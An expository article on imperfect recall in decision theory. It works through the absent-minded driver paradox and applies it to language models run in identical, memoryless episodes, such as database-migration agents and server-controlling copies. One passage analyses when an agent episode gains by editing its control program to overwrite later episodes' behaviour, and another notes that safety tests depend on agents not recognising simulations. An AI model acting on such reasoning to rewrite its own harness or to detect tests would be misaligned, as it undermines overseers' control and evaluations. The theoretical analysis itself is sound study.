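# Planning-optimal and action-optimal choice for AI models run in repeated episodes without memory

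## Identical episodes with no shared memory, and the absent-minded driver

A decision problem has *imperfect recall* when the decision maker can lose information it once held, such as whether it has already faced the current choice. Large language models face such problems in ordinary use. A company can run one model thousands of times on inputs the model cannot tell apart, and no run has access to what happened in the others. An *episode* is one run of a model from input to end, and a *task* is the set or sequence of episodes that together produce one payoff.

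A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input the model can receive. The same policy applies in every episode, so episodes with the same input have the same action probabilities. A policy is *planning-optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected payoff, as calculated before any episode begins. It is *action-optimal* if no action has a higher expected payoff than following the policy, as calculated from inside one episode and assuming the other episodes follow that policy.

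The two standards lead to the same behaviour when a decision maker has perfect memory, but can lead to different behaviour without it. The usual example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Game theorists have disputed ever since whether the driver, once on the road, has a reason to depart from his plan.

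### How a language model runs

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The function takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program, the decoder, usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer or action is complete.

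Nothing in this process carries over to the next run. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, with no variables that hold a history. The next prompt must therefore contain any earlier information the next call depends on. A chat assistant appears to remember the conversation only because the product sends the earlier messages with each new one. Coding assistants work the same way. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the client program reassembles the input from the instructions, tool definitions and full message history on every call, and the provider's servers keep no state between calls. Many current products store notes and profiles outside the model, but these affect an episode only when the product copies them into the model's input (*Six misconceptions about large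 language models*, 2026).

If two episodes of one model have the same input, word for word, and the same decoder settings, the output probabilities are the same in both, because nothing else enters the calculation. The sampled outputs can still differ. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support agent that responds to a refund request by looking up the order with probability 0.637, escalating the case with 0.202, asking a question with 0.142 and refusing with 0.019. If two episodes receive the same request, their first actions will differ about 53% of the time (the squares of the four probabilities add up to 0.467). Even when their actions differ, both episodes follow the same policy.

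The same holds for a model that reasons at length before it acts. Its reasoning is also sampled token by token, so it may reason differently in two episodes and choose different actions. But the probability of each action, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it, depends only on the weights, the input and the decoder settings. If the model calls a tool partway through and gets different results in the two episodes, the inputs then differ, and the action probabilities may differ too.

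Two features of real systems qualify the argument. First, providers process many users' requests together in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that a different batch can shift the computed probabilities slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports measurements across several models and graphics chips in which the effect is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. "The same policy" therefore means the same up to small numerical noise. Second, the decoder's randomness comes from a deterministic number generator, so two matched copies that start it from the same state will produce identical outputs token for token. The mathematics below therefore assumes that each episode makes its own independent draw.

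### The driver and his decision tree

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver sits in a bar, planning his way home. To get there, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while he is still in the bar, and he has no notes or other aids on the road.

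Game theorists draw such a problem as a *decision tree*. At each branching point, a player or chance acts. Each path from the root to a tip is one possible course of events, and the tip is labeled with the payoff. The driver's tree has two branching points and three tips: exit at once (payoff 0), continue and then exit (4), and continue twice (1).

An *information set* is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart. He knows which group he is in, but he must follow the same policy at every point in it. The driver has a single information set, which contains both intersections.

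*Absentmindedness* is the special case of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. A card player who has forgotten her opening bid has imperfect recall, but she still knows that she is making her second bid. The absent-minded driver does not know whether he is making his first choice or his second.

### The value of a policy

A policy for the driver is a single number p, the probability that he continues when he reaches an intersection. He exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He continues and then exits with probability p(1 − p) and gets 4. He continues twice with probability p² and gets 1. The expected payoff, judged from the bar, is

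V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Completing the square puts this into a form from which the maximum can be read off:

V(p) = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)².

The squared term is never negative, so V(p) reaches its maximum of 4/3 only at p = 2/3. The planning-optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is also Piccione and Rubinstein's answer. The table compares this policy with some alternatives. Piccione and Rubinstein report the payoffs of the coin toss and the best policy. The other entries, except the payoffs of the two deterministic plans, are calculated from the formulas above.

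| p (probability of continuing) | First exit (worth 0) | Second exit (worth 4) | Motel (worth 1) | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A driver who never randomizes can only always exit or always continue, and the better of these plans yields 1. A driver with a working memory can continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which yields 4. Without memory he cannot guarantee that outcome, because he must follow the same policy at both exits. If he continues with probability p, his chance of continuing and then exiting is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. He reaches that maximum at p = 1/2, but this policy also sends him into the disastrous area half the time. The best policy is p = 2/3, which gets him home slightly less often and leaves him at the motel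 more often, but sends him into the disastrous area less often.

The expected payoff curve is nearly flat around its maximum. With p = 0.6 the driver still gets 1.32 on average, and an error of one percentage point around p = 2/3 lowers his expected payoff by 0.0003. The best policy lies in the range where numerical noise moves a model's probabilities most, but such small shifts barely lower the expected payoff.

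Random choice rarely beats every definite plan for a single decision maker, and it can do so here because the driver is absentminded. If a course of events can pass through each information set at most once, the probability of an action there is never multiplied by itself in the expected payoff. The payoff is then a straight line in that probability, so it is highest at an end, where the decision maker takes one action for certain. Piccione and Rubinstein use this reasoning, following an older result by John Isbell, to prove that without absentmindedness some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. The driver's p is multiplied by itself in the probability of reaching the motel, so his expected payoff is a curve that can peak between the ends.

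On longer roads, the expected payoff can be a higher-degree polynomial in the probability of continuing. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) write the value of any problem of this kind as a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, whose degree is at most the largest number of decisions on one path. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) includes a road with three intersections, where only the third exit pays (10) and driving past it pays 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is 10p² − 9p³. This is highest at p = 20/27, or about 0.74, where it is about 1.83. Always continuing yields 1, and a driver who could count intersections would get 10.

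### One task that calls the same model twice

The absent-minded driver problem has a direct software equivalent. Suppose a company has an AI agent move a live service to a new database in two stages. After each stage, a control program starts a fresh episode of the model with the same input, a description of the job and the question of whether to switch the service over now or continue. Switching after stage one loses customer records and is worth 0. Switching after stage two completes the job and is worth 4. If neither episode switches, the control program cancels the move and leaves the old database in place, which is worth 1.

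The input contains no stage number and no log of earlier episodes, so the model cannot tell which stage has just ended. Whoever trained or instructed the model has in effect chosen one p for both stages. With p = 2/3, the average payoff is 4/3. A more intelligent model could not raise this average, because it could not deduce the stage from the input either.

In this example, an engineer who noticed the problem could add the stage number. Other systems leave such information out on purpose. Laboratories and regulators test AI agents in simulated environments, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out that these tests are informative only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world, so it must not remember having been in a simulation before. Privacy law can also keep an agent from storing information. The 2023 work describes an AI assistant that takes over from a human driver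 after a serious error and has to judge how well that person drives in general, even though the law may forbid it to keep any record of them.

### Copies that run side by side

The two episodes can also happen at the same time. Suppose one copy of a model controls a main server and another controls a spare, and both copies receive the same input. Each copy decides whether to shut down its server, but it cannot tell from the input which server it controls. Shutting down the main server takes the service offline, for a payoff of 0 whatever happens to the spare. Shutting down only the spare saves money, for a payoff of 4. Leaving both on has a payoff of 1.

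The tree can start with the main server's copy and then show the spare's, though this order is arbitrary. Neither copy sees what the other does, so both branching points belong to one information set, as the two intersections do. If p is the probability of leaving a server on, the value V is again 4p(1 − p) + p². Unlike the driver, who never reaches the second intersection after exiting at the first, the spare's copy still runs after the main server has gone down, but its choice then changes nothing, so V is unaffected.

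Game theory has long treated groups this way. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with reading the forgetful decision maker as an organization whose agents share the same interests, cannot communicate, and follow instructions given beforehand. More recent work on team games does the same, and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a team as a single player with imperfect recall. Copies of one model fit the description better than most human teams do, because colleagues at the main server and the spare can hold different instructions, whereas identical copies with identical inputs cannot.

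Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more everyday case, in which a content recommender runs on many people's phones and is out of contact with its makers for a day. The makers want to learn which content works, but they learn very little if every phone shows the same item. Since every phone runs the same policy, the policy has to randomize to produce variety. In a simplified version with two phones and two items, the payoff is 1 if the phones show different items and 0 otherwise. If the policy shows the first item with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p(1 − p). The best policy shows each item with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 1/2, while any deterministic policy has a payoff of 0.

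### When the two standards agree

Within an episode, the right action depends on what it implies for the other episodes, and there are two main theories about this. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the decision maker judges an act by what it causes, and so compares the options in this episode while holding the acts in all others fixed. The driver would ask what happens if he exits at this intersection but continues at the other with probability q, as his existing policy prescribes.

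Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the decision maker judges an act by what to expect given that he does it, including what the act shows about other episodes. A driver who settles on a new probability at one intersection has evidence that he settles on the same one at the other, so he compares policies that change the probability at both. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues note that the two theories coincide when there is no absentmindedness.

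They also agree with each other and with the plan in a large class of cases where absentmindedness is present but harmless. Suppose the same promotional email arrives in 1,000 inboxes, and a filter starts a separate model episode for each copy, with the same input every time. Let p be the probability of letting the message through. A delivered message is worth 1 for each of the 300 recipients who welcome it and −1 for each of the 700 who find it a nuisance, and a blocked message is worth 0. The value of the policy is 300p − 700p = −400p, so the planner sets p to 0 and blocks every copy.

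The model has no information about whose inbox it is guarding in a given episode. The recipient wants the message in 300 of the 1,000 episodes, so letting it through is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. This is the planner's total of −400 divided by the number of episodes, so it has the same sign. The choices in the other 999 episodes don't matter here, because their results are added to the total separately. CDT holds those choices fixed and finds a loss of 0.4, while EDT treats all 1,000 choices as changing together and finds a loss of 400, so both block the message.

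The same reasoning applies to any task with a fixed number of episodes whose payoff is the sum of each episode's own result. If episode i yields aᵢ when the model continues and bᵢ when it exits, then continuing with probability p has an expected value equal to the sum of all the bᵢ plus p times the sum of all the differences aᵢ − bᵢ, which is linear in p. If the model in one episode gives equal weight to each position it might occupy, its expected gain from continuing rather than exiting is the average of these differences, which is positive exactly when their sum is. This gain does not depend on the policy q followed in the other episodes. Most routine uses of a model on repeated inputs are roughly of this type, and for them the choice between planning-optimal and action-optimal behaviour makes no practical difference.

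Both conditions are necessary. The driver's payoff is a sum of separate results, but his number of episodes isn't fixed. He earns nothing at the first intersection whether he exits or continues, and at the second he earns 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing. If both intersections always came up, the value would be 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, and he would exit each time and collect 4. But if he exits at the first intersection, he never reaches the second. In the two-server case, both copies always run, but the payoff isn't a sum of separate results, because the saving on the spare is worth something only if the main server stays up.

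For two episodes that share one policy, the coefficient of p² in V(p) is the payoff when both continue plus the payoff when both exit, minus the two payoffs when one continues and the other exits. It is zero when the payoff is a plain sum over the episodes, and V is then a straight line. It is negative when the episodes gain from acting differently, as with the phones, where it is −2, and a random policy may then beat both deterministic ones. It is positive when the episodes gain from matching, and the best policy is then deterministic, although the better action within one episode can still depend on what the other is likely to do. For the servers it is 1 + 0 − 4 − 0 = −3, the same as in the driver's V(p). Because this coefficient isn't zero, the driver at one intersection has to consider how he behaves at the other.

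## Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox: why an episode would revise the plan

In the bar, the driver only compares whole policies. At an intersection, he must also estimate the probability that he has already passed an exit and predict what he will do if another lies ahead. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that a natural way of doing both leads him to abandon the plan he rightly chose in the bar.

### The driver who cannot randomize

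Suppose the driver can only exit every time or continue every time. In the bar he picks "continue", which is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the one he is at. Exiting now yields 0 if this is the first intersection and 4 if it is the second, for an average of 2. Continuing takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Exiting looks better, so he exits. But if he reasons this way at every intersection, he exits at the first one, drives into the disastrous area and gets 0.

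The argument for exiting also undermines itself. A driver who exits at every intersection cannot have passed one, so he must be at the first. Exiting there yields 0 and continuing to the motel yields 1, so he should continue. But if he always continues, he could be at either intersection, and the argument for exiting applies again.

When people abandon a plan, economists usually explain it by a change in tastes or by new information. Neither applies to the driver. He wants the same things as before, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, so he learns nothing by reaching one.

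Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to a conflict between two principles. Under the first, a person who has chosen an optimal plan doesn't need to reconsider it when carrying it out unless their information or preferences have changed, so the driver should continue. Under the second, a person should always choose whatever has the highest expected payoff given their current beliefs, so the driver should exit. With perfect memory the two principles always lead to the same choice, so a theorist can use both without noticing that they differ.

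### The driver who can randomize

A random policy raises the driver's expected payoff to 4/3, but the conflict remains. Suppose he has planned to continue with probability 2/3. In 300 such drives, he reaches the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times on average, so 3/5 of his visits are to the first. Piccione and Rubinstein take this long-run share as his belief that he is at the first intersection. In general, if he has been continuing with probability q, he believes he is at the first intersection with probability a = 1/(1 + q). There are other rules for forming this belief, but the paradox does not depend on which one he uses.

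Now suppose he can pick a new probability p for this intersection and for any later one. If he is at the first, his expected payoff is the familiar 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his belief gives

W(p) = a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

With a = 3/5, this is 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p². Keeping the plan (p = 2/3) is worth 1.6, while switching to p = 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, the maximum. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection averages only V(1/3) = 1, a quarter less than under the plan.

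The figure of 1.6 is odd, since the same plan was worth 4/3 in the bar. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their first critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss a point Grove and Halpern had made about this gap. In the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but on the road he would refuse it, although he knew all along that he would get there. The gap arises because 1.6 is an average over visits to exits, while 4/3 is an average over drives. Only drives that pass the first exit pay anything, and each includes two visits, so their payoffs are counted twice.

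### The policy that an episode would not replace

Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy *time-consistent* if the driver, at an intersection and with beliefs that fit the policy, cannot find a better one for the rest of the journey. To find such a policy, collect the terms of W(p):

W(p) = 4(1 − a) + (7a − 3)p − 3ap².

The slope of this curve is 7a − 3 − 6ap, which is zero at

p = (7a − 3)/(6a).

This is the driver's best reply to his belief. If a were below 3/7, the formula would be negative and he would exit, but a = 1/(1 + q) is never below 1/2. The best reply is 2/3 only if a = 1, so on reconsidering he would keep the plan only if he were certain that he had not passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable for someone who continues two times out of three.

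Joseph Halpern, one of the critics, defended a version of it by assuming that the driver reviews his plan only at the first intersection he reaches and then sticks to what he decides there. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted this assumption. A driver who wants to change his plan can perhaps infer that he has had no earlier chance to do so, but a driver who confirms his plan can't rule out the second intersection in this way.

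Substituting a = 1/(1 + q) into the best reply gives (4 − 3q)/6. A policy is time-consistent if it is the best reply to itself, so q = (4 − 3q)/6. The only solution is q = 4/9, the probability that the driver continues at each intersection. His expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27 (about 1.19), less than the 1.25 he would expect from tossing a coin at each intersection.

The table gives the result of the review for several starting policies, calculated from the formulas above.

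| Policy q so far | Belief a in being at the first intersection | Expected payoff from keeping q | Best replacement p | Expected payoff from the replacement | V(p), if the driver uses p at every intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.64 | 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.60 | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.04 | 0.58 |

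Revising can improve a plan. A driver who starts from "always exit" reaches the best plan in one revision, because he knows he is at the first intersection. A driver who starts from the best plan and keeps revising would change his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, with each change half as large as the one before, and would settle at 4/9.

Another example in the 1997 article shows that the conflict can arise even when the best policy is not random. The decision maker passes through one information set up to twice and then through another, and his best policy, even counting random ones, is to choose "left" every time, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches the first information set, he gives equal probability to its two points. Switching to "right" from then on yields 0 at one point and 3 at the other, an average of 1.5, so he wants to abandon the plan.

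### What the driver assumes he controls

All of these calculations assume that the present episode changes its own behaviour and that of every later episode, while any earlier episode has kept to the old policy. For example, the driver might consider lowering his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3. If he is at the first intersection, he changes his behaviour at both, and his expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. If he is at the second, he changes only the last choice, and his expected payoff rises from 2 to 3. He loses 1/3 with probability 0.6 and gains 1 with probability 0.4, for an expected net gain of 0.2.

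So the whole advantage comes from the case in which the driver continued past the first exit with probability 2/3 and now leaves the highway with probability 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 at the first intersection and 1/3 at the second is worth 2 on average, more than any single policy can achieve. But the driver can only do this if he revises his plan at the second intersection and not at the first, and he has the same beliefs and reasons at both. If he accepts the argument at the second, he already accepted it at the first, and continued there with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3.

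Piccione and Rubinstein's definition assumes that the driver can commit himself to a future course of action, and they acknowledge that this is naive if he knows that he may revise the plan again later. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reject the assumption. They argue that the driver at one intersection decides only what he does there, which in their view removes the paradox.

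### A program that offers to replace itself

In their reply to the critics, Piccione and Rubinstein restated the problem using a computer program that the driver runs at each intersection. The program takes the three payoffs as input and returns the "rational" probabilities of exiting and continuing. Before it acts, it prints a question, and the driver can type Y to carry out the result or N to erase the program and install another, which from then on automatically continues with a stated probability p*.

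A driver who trusts the program should presumably type Y whatever p* is. But if the program returns the planning-optimal 2/3 and the driver assumes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, his belief in being at the first one is 3/5, and W(p*) is above 1.6 for every p* between 0 and 2/3. He then maximizes his expected payoff by typing N to any of those offers. Only a program that returns the time-consistent policy, 4/9, withstands every such offer. (The reply prints 5/9 as the probability of continuing. This must be a slip, since the original article gives 5/9 as the probability of exiting, which agrees with the algebra.) The reply notes that other tests would defeat this policy too. A simple one is to ask the question once, in the bar, with p* = 2/3. The driver should then type N, since 4/3 is more than 32/27.

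Most deployed models are not in this driver's position. An episode that only answers a request changes nothing for the next one, so it has no way to type N. In the database example, the model would be in that position if the agent had permission to edit the control program. An episode could then make the control program stop calling the model and instead choose randomly between "switch" and "continue", with a probability the episode sets. Editing the instructions that later episodes read would be different, because a later episode could tell from the changed text that an earlier one had run.

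Even with such a permission, the calculation is sound only if the chance to use it is rare. Suppose that after each stage the offer to install p* = 1/3 comes up with probability e, and that the model always accepts. With probability e, the offer comes after stage one and the task is worth 1 on average. Otherwise the first episode continues with probability 2/3, and what follows is worth 3 if the offer comes now and 2 if it doesn't. The total is

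e + (1 − e)(2/3)(2 + e) = 4/3 + e/3 − 2e²/3.

The expected payoff from accepting is above 4/3 when e is below 1/2, and highest, at 1.375, when e is 1/4. If every episode receives the offer, it is 1. An occasional offer helps because it sometimes makes the two stages behave differently, which the model cannot arrange by itself. A planner who knew about the offers would plan to accept them when they are rare and refuse them when they are certain. Once the decision tree includes the ability to overwrite later behaviour, the planner and the model in a single episode no longer have to disagree about whether to use it.

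### Forgetting without absentmindedness

Piccione and Rubinstein showed that a plan can also fail the review without absentmindedness, when the decision maker merely forgets something he once saw. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call their example the match-nature game. Chance picks left or right with equal probability, and the decision maker sees which. He can stop and collect 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets what he saw and has to name a side:

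| Chance picked | He stops | He goes on and names left | He goes on and names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after left, and to go on after right and then name right. Its expected payoff is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But if chance picks left, the plan yields 2, while going on and naming left would yield 3, so the decision-maker wants to revise the plan. No other plan avoids this problem, because he wants his later self to name whichever side chance picked, but he can give only one instruction for that choice.

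Unlike the driver, he would profit from the revision if he could carry it out. He would get 3 after left and 4 after right, or 3.5 on average, which is more than any plan yields. But he would have to name different sides at two points that he supposedly cannot tell apart, which requires remembering something. If he goes on after left and his later self follows the original plan, he gets −6.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), Pierpaolo Battigalli objects to the assumption. He asks how the decision maker can plan to change a later choice when nothing at that later point will reveal that she has left the plan. She will believe that she followed it and will name the side it prescribes. The objection is stronger if the decision maker is a team, since a colleague who makes the later choice would take the handover as a sign that chance had picked right rather than left. Battigalli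 argues that any way of passing the message on belongs in the description of the problem, which is then a different problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that this suits teams with poor communication, but pointed out that an order can get through where a full report cannot. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell it to open fire. Similarly, in a chain of model calls where one call reads a long file and the next receives just a short message, the first call can revise the plan only if the message has room for an instruction.

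Battigalli proposed a weaker test, in which the decision maker may change her present action and any choices that the original plan would never have reached, but expects to follow the plan everywhere else. Every optimal plan passes this test, but so do some inferior ones. In his variant of the game, the best plan is worth 4, and a plan worth 3.5 also passes.

The third example in Piccione and Rubinstein produces the same difficulty without any chance move. A person picks one of two passwords, forgets which, and then has to enter it again. Picking and repeating "right" is worth 2, picking and repeating "left" is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0. If she plans on "left" but can reset both choices when she makes the first one, she switches to "right" and gets 2, so the optimal and time-consistent plans coincide. If she makes the more modest assumption that she controls only her present choice,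 she sticks with the inferior plan, "left", because changing one entry alone takes her from 1 to 0. The assumption that she can reset both choices, which misled the driver, therefore gives the right answer here.

Time consistency doesn't guarantee a good plan either, even without absentmindedness. In another example from the same article, a person comes to two points that she can tell apart, in a random order she isn't told. At each she can stop or go on. Stopping at the earlier point is worth 3, stopping at the later one 0, and never stopping 2. The best plan is to stop at either point, which is worth 3. But if she plans to go on at both points, then at each one she gives probability 1/2 to being at the earlier one. Stopping is then worth 1.5 and going on is worth 2, and changing her choice at the other point doesn't help. So her plan to go on is time consistent, even though it is worse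 than the plan to stop.

Piccione and Rubinstein also proved that the two standards must agree under the following condition. There is no absentmindedness, and whenever two courses of events diverge by chance but end in the same information set, the decision maker has passed through the same information sets on the way to both. The match-nature game violates this condition because she saw left in one case and right in the other. The game with two points also violates it, because she can reach one point either directly or after visiting the other. The password problem meets it, since she forgets only her own choice. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) reports a similar equivalence for games with "A-loss recall", in which anything a player forgets can be traced to the player's own earlier actions.

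### The authors' own position

Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that commitment to the planning-optimal policy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", so they were not recommending the time-consistent policy. In the next paragraph they wrote that they had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. The two statements are compatible. No policy earns the driver more than 4/3 on average, so if he can bind himself in the bar, he should. They left open whether a driver who has not bound himself, and who thinks the matter through at an intersection, has a valid argument for sticking to 2/3 or for leaving it.

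Piccione and Rubinstein considered two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to treat the driver at each intersection as a separate agent who takes the other's behaviour as fixed, and they proved that every optimal policy passes that test. The other is to give up maximizing expected payoff in such situations. Leonard Savage's theory, the standard foundation for expected utility, requires the possible states of the world to be independent of what the person does. The probability of "I am at the second intersection" depends on how the driver acts at the first, so it is not a state in Savage's sense. Giving up maximization there would remove the challenge to the plan, but the driver would have no method for reasoning on the road.

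By the time Piccione and Rubinstein replied, several critics had argued for the original plan, each with different assumptions about when the driver reviews it and how much he controls. The two noted that Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman had also argued for a policy other than the planning-optimal one, and wrote that they were "still confused" about the resolution. They maintained that the paradox is strongest for a driver who cannot randomize, since nothing guarantees that a decision maker has a random device. More broadly, they objected that the decision tree does not specify whether there is a planning stage, whether the driver may change his policy on the way, or whether he may change it again afterwards. With perfect recall none of this affects the answer, so game theorists had not needed to specify it.

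## The Aumann-Hart-Perry reply: one episode decides only for itself

In their reply, Aumann and colleagues argued that what the driver controls follows from the decision tree. At one intersection, he determines only what he does there, not what he does at the other one, "where he isn't". But he knows that whatever reasoning leads him to an action at one intersection also leads him to it at the other.

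The driver controls only his action at the current intersection, so he compares exiting with continuing there while holding fixed the probability q that he continues at the other intersection. He reasons the same way at both, so q must equal the probability of continuing that he settles on here. The policy he settles on must therefore be action-optimal.

Identical episodes of a language model fit these premises closely, since an ordinary episode cannot change another's output and all the episodes share one policy. A model can also know both facts, because they follow from how language models run.

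### What one action is worth at an intersection

Suppose the driver continues with probability q at the other intersection and is considering probability p at this one. If he is at the first intersection, continuing takes him to the second, where he exits with probability 1 − q for a payoff of 4 and continues with probability q for a payoff of 1. That is worth 4 − 3q on average, so his choice of p is worth p(4 − 3q). If he is at the second intersection, p is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. He gives the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + q) and the second q/(1 + q), as before. The value of p is then

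H(p, q) = [p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q).

For a fixed q this is a straight line in p, with slope

(4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

The numerator is the slope at q of the value of a whole policy, since V(p) = 4p − 3p² and V′(q) = 4 − 6q. So the slope the driver sees at an intersection is V′(q)/(1 + q), which has the same sign as the slope the planner sees in the bar.

The driver should continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if q is above 2/3. The slope is zero only at q = 2/3, where both actions are worth 8/5. Exiting yields 4 if he is at the second intersection, which has probability 2/5. Continuing yields 2 on average from the first intersection and 1 from the second, so it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The planning-optimal policy is therefore the only one that passes the test.

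Unlike in the earlier calculation, the driver now expects no gain from lowering his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3. If he is at the second intersection, the change still gains him 1. If he is at the first, he now loses 2/3 instead of 1/3, because he will still continue with probability 2/3 at the second. Weighted by 2/5 and 3/5, the gain and the loss cancel.

The test is somewhat unsatisfying because 2/3 passes it by making every action equally good. If the other episode continues with probability 2/3, this one loses nothing by always exiting, so it is unclear why it should continue with probability 2/3. Yudkowsky raises this point in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* and describes the usual rule for such cases, which is to find the policy that makes all the options look equally good when you assume you follow it, and then follow it. Aumann and colleagues' second premise gives the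 rule some support. If the driver concludes that he should always exit, the same reasoning makes him exit at the other intersection too, so q is 0 and continuing is better. If he concludes that he should always continue, q is 1 and exiting is better. A driver who cannot randomize therefore has no policy that passes the test.

### Why the best plan always passes

Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same test in their original article as the "modified multiself" approach, and they thanked Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. The older multiself approach, which goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, treats each information set as a separate player. The driver has only one information set, so he would be a single player who controls both intersections, and the policy that passes is to continue with probability 4/9. The modified approach places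 a separate self at each *visit* to the information set. Each self takes its twin's behaviour as given, whatever it is considering for itself.

Under this version, Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every planning-optimal policy passes in any decision problem with one decision maker (their Proposition 3). Suppose the planner takes any policy and moves a small probability ε from one action to another at every visit to the information set. Each visit changes the expected payoff by the probability of reaching it, times ε, times the gain from switching at that visit alone. A switch can occur at two visits in the same run, but the chance of this is proportional to ε², so it becomes negligible as ε shrinks.

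Inside an episode, the decision maker adds up the same single-visit gains, weighted by his beliefs. His belief that he is at a given visit is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits, so his gain per unit of probability is the planner's slope divided by that number. For the driver, the expected number of visits is 1 + q, which gives V′(q)/(1 + q). If the decision maker could gain by switching actions, the planner could also gain by moving a little probability the same way, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

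If the driver has been continuing with probability 0.6, slightly below the optimum, raising it to 0.61 at this intersection alone gains 0.0025. He visits 1.6 intersections per drive on average, so the planner should gain about 0.004 by raising it at both. The exact gain is 0.0037. The 0.0003 difference comes from drives on which both choices change, which is the ε² part of the argument.

The proof requires the driver to form his beliefs from the long-run share of visits to each intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the best plan fails the test if he instead splits the prior probability of each complete drive evenly among its intersections. The proof also requires the information sets to divide the decision points into separate groups. Board relaxes this condition in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal policy is not action-optimal.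 Piccione and Rubinstein had mentioned a situation of this kind, in which a driver recognises the first intersection when he is there but at the second cannot tell which of the two he has reached.

Proposition 3 compares what the driver plans to do at the intersections with what he has reason to do once he gets there. It does not imply that he would value a bet the same in the bar and on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) illustrate this in *The Forgetful Passenger* with a passenger who cannot control the car. The car exits at each intersection with probability 1/2, and the passenger can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so the ticket is worth $25 and he refuses it. At an intersection, he believes he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, so the chance is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 ×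 1/2 = 1/3. The ticket is now worth about $33, so he buys it.

A planner would also approve of the policy "buy at every intersection", so the change is not inconsistent, even though the passenger knew all along that he would reach an intersection. Under this policy, he loses $30 half the time, loses $60 on two tickets a quarter of the time, and gains $140 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. The second ticket is the profitable one, and he can buy it only after the car has passed the first exit. The planning-optimal and action-optimal policies agree, as Aumann and colleagues say they do in general.

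### Inferior policies can pass too

The converse of Proposition 3 is false. Change the driver's payoffs so that the first exit is worth 2, the second 0 and the motel 3. He can leave at once for 2 or drive to the end for 3, and the outcome to avoid is continuing once and then exiting. From the bar, the value of a policy is

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3p² = 2 − 2p + 3p².

At an intersection, the value of p when the other episode follows q is

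H(p, q) = (2 − 2p + 6pq)/(1 + q).

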